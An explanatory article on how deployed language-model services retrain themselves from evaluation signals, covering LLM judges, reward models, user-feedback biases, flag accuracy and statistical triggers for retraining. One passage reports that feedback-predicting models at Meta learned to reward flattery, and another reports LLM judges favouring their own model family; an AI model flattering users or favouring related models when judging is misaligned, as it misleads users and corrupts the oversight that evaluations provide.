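# Automatic retraining of deployed language models from evaluation signals

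## What does it mean for an LLM service to retrain itself?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on examples of the particular work it will do. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. As people use the model, its mistakes accumulate in the logs, and engineers eventually decide whether a new version is worth the effort.

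Some services now run that last step as an ongoing process. Software scores the model's answers while the service is running, picks out the poor ones and uses them to start more fine-tuning. If the new version passes its tests, it replaces the old one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, describes a process that can ship a new version of the company's coding model as often as every five hours.

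The word "itself" somewhat overstates the service's independence, though. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a loop of this sort in customer service for Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. The service retrains itself in the sense that the model's own failures supply the training material. But a separate, external model finds and diagnoses those failures, engineers repair faults elsewhere in the system, and a person approves each release.

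### One answer's way round the loop

A hypothetical shop uses an LLM service to answer 100,000 customer questions a day. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes. The model answers sixty days, but the shop's rules allow only thirty.

After the user reads the answer and leaves, the service has a log of the exchange, and its evaluator, the component that scores outputs, grades the answer. In this service the evaluator is an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the question, the answer and written criteria in its prompt and returns a grade. Other services use a fixed rule, a software test, or evidence from what the user did next, such as asking again or demanding a human. Others use a reward model, which developers train to predict how good an output is, often from many pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other.

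A reward model's score means little on its own; what counts is the gap between two scores. In the version that Anthropic's researchers used, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, answers A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ have

$$P(\text{a person prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

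so a lead of one point predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%.

In the shoe example, the judge's prompt includes the returns rules, and the judge marks the answer as poor because sixty does not match thirty. That verdict is a flag, and one flag is not enough to start retraining. The trigger, a rule that someone wrote in advance, starts a training round when the number of flags passes some limit or when the share of flagged answers rises. A round is one full cycle of collecting data, training, checking and releasing.

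One way to train the model is to have a person or another model write the correct answer, which the model then learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct answer to imitate. Each answer the model produces receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that answers with a high reward become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule for choosing an output given an input. For a question about the shop's returns, "sixty days" earns a low reward and "thirty days" a higher one, so after enough updates the model should mostly say thirty. Keeta's loop uses a third method, in which a frozen copy of the model reads the diagnosis and the corrected answer, and training moves the predictions of the working copy, which has read neither, towards those of the frozen copy.

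Training data are on-policy if they come from the same version of the model that is being trained. If the shop has replaced the model since the shoe question, the flagged answer is off-policy, and training on it may correct a mistake that the current version no longer makes. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for their short cycle, since producing a new version every few hours keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

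Training ends with a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. Before it replaces the old one, it must pass a set of checks called the release gate. These usually begin with stored test cases and may end with an A/B test, in which the service sends a random share of its live traffic to the new checkpoint and the rest to the old one, then compares the results. Jiang and colleagues require an offline score at least equal to the current version's, then a live comparison with the outside model that theirs is replacing, and then a person's approval. If a checkpoint fails, the service keeps using the old one.

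The last component, the evaluator monitor, is a separate service that runs alongside the loop and checks the evaluator's verdicts, for instance by comparing a sample of them with human judgements. Suppose the shop had extended its return period to sixty days the week before, and nobody had updated the judge's prompt. The answer about the shoes would then be right and the flag wrong, but the trigger would still count the flag, and training would still push the model towards thirty days. Keeta's loop contains something close to a monitor. When the investigation of a failure shows that the verdict lacks support, the team discards the label and recalibrates the evaluator, and the case never reaches training.

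The service also logs the new checkpoint's answers and draws on them in the next round of retraining, which creates a feedback loop. Users take part in this loop without knowing it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that when people keep some outputs and reject others, their choices act as an implicit reward that developers may find difficult to control.

### Better answers without new weights

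A service can improve its answers after a bad score without changing the model, most simply by trying again. *LLM Response Evaluation with Spring AI* (Tzolov, 2025) demonstrates this with a judge that grades each answer from 1 to 4. Any grade below 4 sends the request back to the model with the judge's comments attached, up to fifteen times. The demonstration uses a dummy weather tool that picks one of three temperatures at random, two of them absurd. In the sample run, the judge rejects −255°C for Paris, then passes the second attempt, 15°C, because it is plausible, although the tool drew that number at random too. Retrying gives the current user a better answer, which retraining would come too late to do, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the same question is just as likely to go wrong next time.

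Rewriting the text around the model is easier to confuse with retraining, because its effects do last. Engineers call this surrounding layer the harness: the instructions, rules, memories and tools that the model works with. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives a compact notation for the difference. Write θ for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them and e for new experience. A learning update U takes all three and returns new values of θ and s. With a frozen model it reduces to

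$$U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

and only the stored text changes. *Trace2Policy* (2026) reports a system of this kind that ran for 22 days at a large logistics carrier and resolved 3,349 cases. An LLM rewrote the decision rules after errors, and each rewrite had to pass a regression check, a test that it had not broken what already worked. There are good reasons to stop there. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists the price of changing weights as training infrastructure, the risk that the model forgets older skills, and a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update. Its own frozen agent received only a right-or-wrong verdict after each task, and reached 1.6 times the success rate of a baseline that simply searched the policy documents.

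Changing the weights seems most useful when a model has the guidance it needs but doesn't follow it reliably. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested written rules and trained weights separately on customer-service tasks. Their model diagnosed its own failures. In 56% of them, it found that the guidance it needed was missing, unclear or in a document it had not opened. In the other 44%, it had read clear guidance and not followed it. New rules did more for the first kind of failure. On airline tasks that the original agent had never solved, the rules alone raised success to 27%, and the trained weights alone raised it to 5%. On tasks that the agent had always solved, the trained weights kept success at 95% to 99%, compared with 87% to 93% for the rules. When the researchers removed the rules, the trained model had hardly improved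 at working out airline fees, so the facts had stayed in the text. The users were simulated and the model was small, with 12 billion weights, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a live service, but the general pattern is plausible. If the shop's model answers "sixty" because its prompt doesn't give the correct figure of thirty, adding a line to the prompt is the simpler fix. Retraining is worthwhile when the prompt already includes that line and the model still answers "sixty" one time in twenty.

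"Retrains itself" could describe either online learning or continuous training, which differ in how often the weights change. In online learning, strictly defined, the model shifts a little after every conversation. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from a data-platform company, separates this from continuous training, in which a pipeline may sit idle for a week, run on Monday night and deliver one candidate some hours later. The loops at Cursor and Keeta are continuous training, however short the interval. Jackson and colleagues say their reward signal is noisy and needs large batches before any progress shows. Even *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes learning from live use behind an ordinary chat interface, first collects the conversations in a buffer and trains from that.

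*Position* (2026), which argues for continual reinforcement learning, holds that a deployed system should keep adapting for as long as it receives a reward signal, and that most such systems do not. The reasons for retraining in batches instead are partly practical and partly about control. Each batch produces a checkpoint with a known set of training data, which someone can test, approve or withdraw. If the weights changed after every message, there would be no fixed version to test before release.

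### Where the practice comes from

Continuous training is older than services built on LLMs. It comes from machine-learning operations (MLOps), the practice of keeping models working in production. *Practitioners guide to MLOps* (Salama, Kazmierczak and Schut, 2021) set out a framework for it at Google. Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide describes automatic retraining as a trigger, a training run, a comparison with the current model and a trial on live traffic. The newer loops for LLMs follow the same steps. The guide mainly covers predictive models, whose outputs can usually be checked against what later happens. If a model predicts which customers will leave within 90 days, its predictions can be checked after 90 days. For most chatbot answers, no later event settles whether the reply was good, so the newer loops need an evaluator to judge them, and the evaluator's mistakes carry over into the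 retraining.

Early examples for chat models date from 2022. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Paid crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose the better of two replies, giving 22,000 comparisons in all. The researchers called this "online" training, but they trained a new model each time instead of continuing to train the old one. To check that the gain did not come simply from having more data, they compared two models trained on equal amounts, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one whose data came partly from the updated versions. Later that year, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported two rounds of a similar cycle for an agent that built towers on request.

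*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion weights that Meta put on a website open to adults in the United States and planned to retrain on what they said to it. The paper's title says the agent "continually" learns, but a footnote explains that training happens in large successive batches and that the model does not update online. A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained BlenderBot 3x on the conversations and on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

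These models are far behind current ones, but the BlenderBot data are still useful because Xu and colleagues measured how often flags were correct.

### How many of the flags are right?

For the invented service, suppose that 2% of its 100,000 daily answers are bad. Its evaluator catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, which sounds respectable. One day then looks like this:

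| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Good answers | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All answers | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are correct, about one in four, because good answers outnumber bad ones 49 to 1. With so many good answers, a small error rate on them produces more false flags than a high success rate on the bad answers produces correct ones. If 17% of the answers were bad, about 77% of the same evaluator's flags would be correct.

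BlenderBot 3 was near that 17%, as judged by crowdworkers, and its flags came from users pressing thumbs down. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample. The majority rated as good 38% of the messages that users had marked as off topic, 46% of those marked inappropriate, 53% of those marked nonsensical and 71% of those marked "other", or about 49% when weighted by how often users gave each reason. Not all of these were false flags, since the user knew what she wanted and the crowdworkers had to guess. The flags were still informative, because crowdworkers approved of a much larger share, 82.5%, of the messages that had drawn no reaction. But a training step that treated every thumbs down as correct would have contradicted the crowdworkers about half the time. In the invented service, such a step would push the model away from a good answer in three corrections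 out of four.

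## How does the evaluator decide that an output is poor?

An evaluator checks for a signal that usually accompanies a good answer, such as a passed test or a thumbs up. It makes mistakes when a bad answer has the signal or a good answer lacks it, and each kind of signal is unreliable in different situations. Some signals are available before the user has read the answer, while others take weeks.

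### Checks with a definite answer

The simplest evaluators are ordinary programs. A coding service can run the model's code against unit tests, which call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A service that passes the model's output to other software can check that output against a schema, which lists the required fields and the kind of value each must contain. Most of these checks finish within seconds, so the service can hold back a bad output.

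These checks miss whatever nobody thought to test. If the shop's model files refunds, a request can have every field in place and still contain the wrong amount. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found a large gap of this sort in an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. In one set of 381 test conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had returned nothing. In another set of 100, it failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same transcripts. The agent's typical faults included adding items nobody had ordered and failing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it. Finding these faults requires comparing several turns of a conversation, which the fixed rules did not do.

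Rules can also count things in open-ended text. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the retraining loop behind the AI characters that people chat with on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team used rules to track the length of replies, the share that contain emojis and the use of stock phrases. Unusual reply length also helped them find the prompts that made the model repeat itself endlessly. Someone still has to decide what counts as poor, for example whether 40% of replies containing emojis is too many.

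### LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade qualities that are hard to define with a rule, such as whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful, usually within seconds. Developers may have it score an answer, choose the better of two, or answer yes or no for each item in a list of written criteria, called a rubric.

The rubric limits what the judge can report. The coffee brand's agent also had an LLM judge, whose rubric had only three headings, for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice. None of the notes had any effect, because the automated check didn't read the judge's scores. Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the rubric had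 no place for them. That is plausible, but they sorted the notes by keyword and did not establish how many were right. Two people labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, and found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them. The judge had written notes on 57% of the 220 test conversations. The samples may differ, but many of the notes were probably false alarms, so connecting them directly to the check would have introduced errors.

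Researchers usually test a judge by how often it agrees with people. The raw percentage is misleading when bad answers are rare: in the invented service, a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportion of verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that never flags anything scores 0. The invented service's evaluator judges 94.7% of answers correctly, but chance alone would produce 91.8% agreement, so its kappa is only 0.36.

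Several recent studies found that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked 90 responses for violations of a rubric. The judge agreed with them on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between its judges and the combined labels of five experts, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. Both kinds of agreement are lower on finer scales. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. The model gave the same score as one student 80% of the time and as the other 62%, while the students matched each other 56% of the time.

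A judge can agree with a person about as well as two people agree with each other and still fail on cases that people find clear. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a judge sort responses into four classes by what the model did with its claim after a user disagreed. The judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. But where both people chose the same class, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the classes into two, keeping or dropping the claim, raised that figure to 85.2%. If a service only has to flag poor answers, a yes-or-no question may therefore work better than a finer set of classes.

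A judge may also agree with people partly because both respond to surface features such as length or format. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether a judge's verdict stays the same when only such features change, and whether it moves when the quality under test changes. Judges that passed a threshold for stability averaged 0.945 on the first measure and 0.319 on the second. In the same study, a simple model with access only to surface form reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons.

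### When the judge and the model are related

Judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, meaning a developer's line of related models. This is hard to prove by comparing one judge's ratings of different families, because its own family may write better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The study used four families of openly available models. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in all. No judge graded its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. Across the families, the extra support averaged 6.7 percentage points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

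Familiarity may explain part of this. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusting for predictability shrank the effect by 61%. Answer order caused even more error, with judges changing their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Asking in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes this error, but it also discards any real preference on those pairs. These are small models from 2024, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones.

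Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether stricter criteria stop judges from favoring their own outputs. They turned unit tests and checkable instructions such as "no commas" into yes-or-no questions for twelve judges, so a program could check whether each answer was correct. For each judge, they then divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly so. On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 and two Claude models had ratios of about 1.7 and 1.8, while four of the twelve judges showed no clear preference either way. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, at 97%, so its large ratio is relative to a small error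 rate. In a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias. In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among judges from five families helped more but did not remove the bias entirely. The bias also varies a good deal with the judge and the task. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge with the narrow task of matching recommended titles to catalogue entries treated titles from a model by the same company no differently.

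In a retraining loop, a judge that is lenient toward models from its own family can leave more bad answers unflagged. Suppose the hypothetical service switches to a model from its judge's family, and the judge becomes 50% more likely to pass a bad answer. The judge would then miss 30% of the bad answers instead of 20%, and catch 1,400 a day instead of 1,600.

### Reward models

A reward model scores an answer almost at once, but collecting the comparisons it learns from may take weeks, and those comparisons go out of date. Nie and colleagues tested successive reward models on later batches of annotators' choices. The model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on September's batch but 57.2% on October's, where chance is 50%. On choices that annotators made while chatting with a character, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Adding the new batch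 to the training data raised accuracy again, but it dropped on the next batch.

A reward model learns only from gaps between scores for the same prompt, so training does not make its scores comparable between prompts. A rule such as "flag everything below zero" may therefore pick out a type of conversation instead of poor replies. This happened at Meta, where longer conversations received lower scores. When the team selected the prompts with the lowest average scores, romantic and role-play prompts appeared four times as often as they should have. The team now has the model answer each prompt several times and selects the prompts whose scores vary most.

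Reward models also learn from people who disagree with each other, which makes progress hard to measure. In one experiment, the Meta team had three annotators judge each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. When the team tested against the choice of one annotator picked at random, accuracy stayed at about 59%, so a team with only one label per pair might have concluded that training had no effect.

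### User behaviour

An evaluator can judge an answer by what the user does after reading it. This feedback costs nothing to collect and comes from the people the service is for. Jackson and colleagues track whether an edit by Cursor's coding model stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Most sessions are short, so this feedback arrives within an hour. The researchers expect it to become rarer but clearer as the model takes on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result.

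The same action can mean different things in different services. Meta records whether a user sends another message within ten minutes. In a chat app meant for entertainment, another message suggests interest, but at the shop's help desk it may mean that the first answer failed. Users also react to what they know at the time. The customer who heard that she had sixty days to return her shoes may well press thumbs up and discover the mistake only when the shop refuses the return on day 45.

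Meta trained separate models to predict signals such as a thumbs up or a further message, and Nie and colleagues found four biases in them. One is delayed feedback. Users rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, but do give one to the concrete answer that follows, so the models favoured long answers over questions. Another arises because people often press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the models learn to reward flattery.

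The third bias arises because the proportions of positive and negative reactions differ between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict a thumbs up by recognising the use without assessing the reply. The fourth is that the models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply. Nie and colleagues do not say how large any of these effects was, but they judged them serious enough to stop using the signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The team now uses the signals only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples.

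Researchers disagree about how useful users' comments are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that others have measured the benefit badly. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback, including on artificial cases where the right fix was known. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem more often, but LLM judges often preferred the worse version. If that holds generally, a team can't use an LLM judge to decide whether a complaint was justified, because the user may know something the judge doesn't.

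A service with staff can ask them to judge outputs instead. At Airbnb, support workers see two suggested replies to a customer. They choose the better one, record whether they used it, rate the documents behind it and note any missing knowledge. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, tested on about 2,000 cases whether workers had to give this feedback during the conversation. The first three kinds could wait until the customer had a reply, but the notes on missing knowledge were less reliable when written later: reviewers agreed with 76.5% of those made immediately and 63.9% of those made afterwards.

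### From flags to a failure rate

The invented service's evaluator flags 6.5% of answers, and only about a quarter of those flags are correct. If the evaluator caught every bad answer, that share would rise only to 29%. If it instead wrongly flagged 1% of the good answers rather than 5%, the share would rise to 62%. A second evaluator with the same error rates could regrade the 6,500 flagged answers. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 84% of the answers that both flagged would be bad. Real evaluators share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

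It is possible to estimate how many answers are bad without knowing which ones. The method comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It needs the evaluator's sensitivity, the share of bad answers that it flags (80%), and its specificity, the share of good answers that it leaves alone (95%). If the true failure rate is π, flags come from both groups:

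$$\text{flag rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.065 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.015}{0.75} = 0.02$$

This recovers the true failure rate of 2%. In practice the team must estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the evaluator have graded. When failures are rare, a small error in specificity causes a large relative error in the result. If the team estimated specificity at 94%, the formula would give a failure rate of 0.7%, and at 96% it would give 3.3%. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, 200 hand-graded good answers would leave a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, twice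 the failure rate. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take more than 12,000 such answers. Having people grade 3,000 answers picked at random would give the same precision without an evaluator.

Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in real data. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

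The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the evaluator then flags good and bad answers at the same rate and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 1, the estimate becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With a denominator of 0.05, for example, the formula multiplies any error in the flag rate by 20.

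The formula can also return a negative failure rate when the flag rate is lower than the assumed rate of false flags. In the study of recommended titles, the specificity for one catalogue was based on three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) rounds such results up to zero, which is a possible rate but still an uninformative one. In the extreme case, the coffee brand's check flagged none of the 100 conversations, so no correction could have revealed the 23 defects.

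Finally, the method assumes that the evaluator's error rates have not changed since calibration. The correction still works if the model's failure rate changes, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it to several alternatives. But retraining also changes the kinds of mistakes the model makes, and the evaluator may be worse at catching the new ones. In the earlier example, where the service switched to a model from its judge's family, sensitivity fell to 70% and the flag rate to 6.3%. With the old calibration, the formula gives a failure rate of 1.7%. The team would see an improvement, although 2% of the answers were still bad. They would need fresh human grades to find the error.

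## When should flags start a new training round?

About three in four of the invented service's flags are wrong, so a single flag is a poor reason to retrain. The trigger can instead be a set date, a number of similar failures, a flag rate above a limit, or a statistical test that detects a change. Some teams use no trigger and start each round when the previous one ends.

A fixed schedule starts a round at set times, such as every night or every Monday, and flags only affect what goes into the training data, so a brief burst of them can't start a round. But the schedule runs rounds even when nothing is wrong, and users may wait a full interval for a fix. Running rounds back to back works like a schedule whose interval is the length of a round, and Cursor's five-hour cycle comes close to this. Nobody then has to decide when to retrain, but more depends on the release gate. If one release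 in a hundred were worse than the version it replaced, a service releasing every five hours would ship a bad one about every three weeks.

### Counting similar failures

The logistics carrier in *Trace2Policy* started an update when five or more confirmed errors had the same root cause. The system could group errors this way because human auditors were already reviewing every case. An update usually changed one or two written rules and no model weights. In production, a person wrote the rules. The threshold of five was therefore for a small, readable edit, and the researchers did not compare it with other numbers.

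Grouping failures by cause makes the count more informative, because five failures with the same cause suggest something to fix, while five unrelated ones may be bad luck. *Ecdysis* (2026) describes a system that repairs an agent's harness and gives priority to groups of failures that span at least two tasks. Repeated failure on one task doesn't show that the fault is general.

A threshold of five would work badly in a busy service with an automatic evaluator. The carrier resolved about 150 cases a day, and people had confirmed the errors. The invented service produces 4,900 false flags a day, many of them similar, because an evaluator that misreads a returns rule will probably keep misreading it the same way. A quirk that caused only 0.1% of the false flags would produce about five "similar failures" a day. The threshold has to grow with traffic, or a person has to review each group before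 it counts. The carrier's count may have been too low, since auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding and may have missed some of its errors.

### How large a rise is more than chance?

A limit on the flag rate needs no grouping, but someone has to choose the limit. Suppose the invented service saves money by scoring a random 1,000 of its answers each day. On average it flags 65 of them, or 6.5%, and the luck of the sample moves that figure by a typical amount, the standard deviation, of

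$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.065 \times 0.935}{1000}} \approx 0.0078$$

or 0.78 percentage points. A team that chose 7% because it is a round number would start a round on about one day in four with nothing wrong.

A control chart, a method from factory quality control, sets limits three standard deviations either side of the normal flag rate, here at 4.2% and 8.8%. A day below the lower limit is also worth checking, since the evaluator may have stopped catching failures. If nothing has changed, the flag rate will cross the upper limit about once in 500 days. But the chart responds slowly. If real failures double to 4%, the flag rate rises to 8.0%, which is still under the limit, and the chart gives an alarm on only about one day in six. The average wait would be six days, during which the service would send out 12,000 more bad answers than usual.

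Several slightly high days in a row are stronger evidence than one, and a control chart of this kind ignores that. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. With $x_t$ as the day's flag rate in percent and the sum starting at zero,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 7.25)$$

where 7.25 is halfway between the normal rate and the 8.0% that the team wants to catch. Ordinary days pull the sum back towards zero. Suppose the team sets the alarm at 2, and three days come in at 8.1%, 7.6% and 8.4%. The sum goes to 0.85, 1.20 and 2.35, so the alarm comes on the third day, although no single day reached 8.8%. Set this way, CUSUM needs between three and four days on average to notice the doubling, with false alarms about as rare as the control chart's.

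### What if the team looks every day?

A team might instead run an ordinary significance test each morning, with an alarm whenever chance alone would produce so high a flag rate less than 5% of the time. For one morning, that is a 5% risk of a false alarm. Over thirty independent days in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

Dashboards often test a rolling window, so successive tests share most of their data. For a given number of tests, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but doesn't eliminate it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) re-ran a rolling 5% test at every new observation on streams where nothing had changed. The test gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams built from assistant responses and 67% of those built from summaries. Li's tests compared a judge's scores with fixed human grades, but repeatedly testing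 a flag rate can also produce false alarms.

For a month of daily tests, a team can divide the 5% by thirty and use a cutoff of 0.17% a day. But monitoring usually has no end date, and Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test repeated without end will eventually give a false alarm on a stable model. Control charts and CUSUM allow false alarms but control how far apart they are. Other tests limit the chance of ever getting one.

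These tests work like a series of bets. The team starts with a stake of 1 and bets, one answer at a time, that the flag rate has risen, at odds that are fair if it is still 6.5%. In the invented service, each flag could multiply the stake by 0.080/0.065, or about 1.23, and each unflagged answer by 0.920/0.935, or about 0.984. At a true rate of 6.5% the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets make no money on average. A result called Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends as a basis for continuous monitoring, then limits how often luck can make the stake $W_t$ large:

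$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t) \le \alpha$$

With α at 5%, the test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. The team can check the stake after every answer, for years, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

If the flag rate goes to 8.0% on the first day, the stake grows about 5.7-fold a day and passes 20 on the second. But it shrinks by about 80% on a typical quiet day, and after ten of those it would take about eleven days at 8.0% to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this because its sum can't fall below zero, but it lacks the lifetime guarantee. Li's test sizes each bet from earlier observations and can bet nothing when they show no sign of change. It gave false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and, on the assistant responses, caught each of three changes to the judge 97% of the time. Page–Hinkley, a relative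 of CUSUM, also rarely gave false alarms, but it caught the subtlest change in only 8% of runs on the same data.

The guarantee holds only if the normal flag rate is steady. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that detectors of a related type gave an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. The harm came from the automatic response to alarms, and the paper concludes that the missing piece is a response that does limited harm when the alarm is wrong. The shop could have a similar problem in January, when questions about returns surge. If those questions draw more flags than others, a valid test will detect a real change that gives no reason to retrain.

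### A worse model or a stricter evaluator?

None of these methods can identify what changed. For 1,000 scored answers a day, two quite different faults look like this:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Flag rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 16 | 49 | 6.5% | 25% |
| Real failures double to 4% | 32 | 48 | 8.0% | 40% |
| Evaluator's false-flag rate rises from 5% to 7% | 16 | 69 | 8.5% | 19% |

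A vendor's update to the judge could cause the change in the last row. The control chart would then give an alarm on about one day in three, compared with one in six for the real decline, so it would usually give an alarm sooner for a fault in the judge than for a decline in the model. More data wouldn't help tell the two apart, because a false-flag rate of about 6.5% would produce the same 8.0% flag rate as the real decline.

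Retraining does the most harm after the evaluator's change, when it is least needed. Four flags in five are then wrong, so a round that trains on them pushes the model away from good answers even more often than before. Telling a fault in the evaluator from a fault in the model requires information besides the flag rate, such as answers that people have already graded.

### Do schedules beat alarms?

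Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared triggers over 3,933 simulated runs. In the main simulation, a classifier made 10,000 predictions, and the correct answers began to follow a different pattern halfway through. Each trigger could start at most 5, 10 or 20 rounds. The statistical test was ADWIN, which compares older and newer errors in a window of recent ones. Average accuracy after the change, for a model frozen between rounds, was:

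| Trigger | Sudden change | Gradual change | Pattern switching back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical test | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule won clearly on sudden and gradual change. The threshold's lead on the switching pattern could be chance.

The threshold did worse because it used 66% to 77% of its training rounds before anything had changed. Dasari had set it at a 27% error rate over the latest 200 predictions, when the normal rate was 23.8%. Chance alone typically moves the error rate by three points over 200 predictions, so the limit was only about one standard deviation above normal. The trigger also checked it at every step. The result is evidence against limits set that close to the noise, and weaker evidence against thresholds in general.

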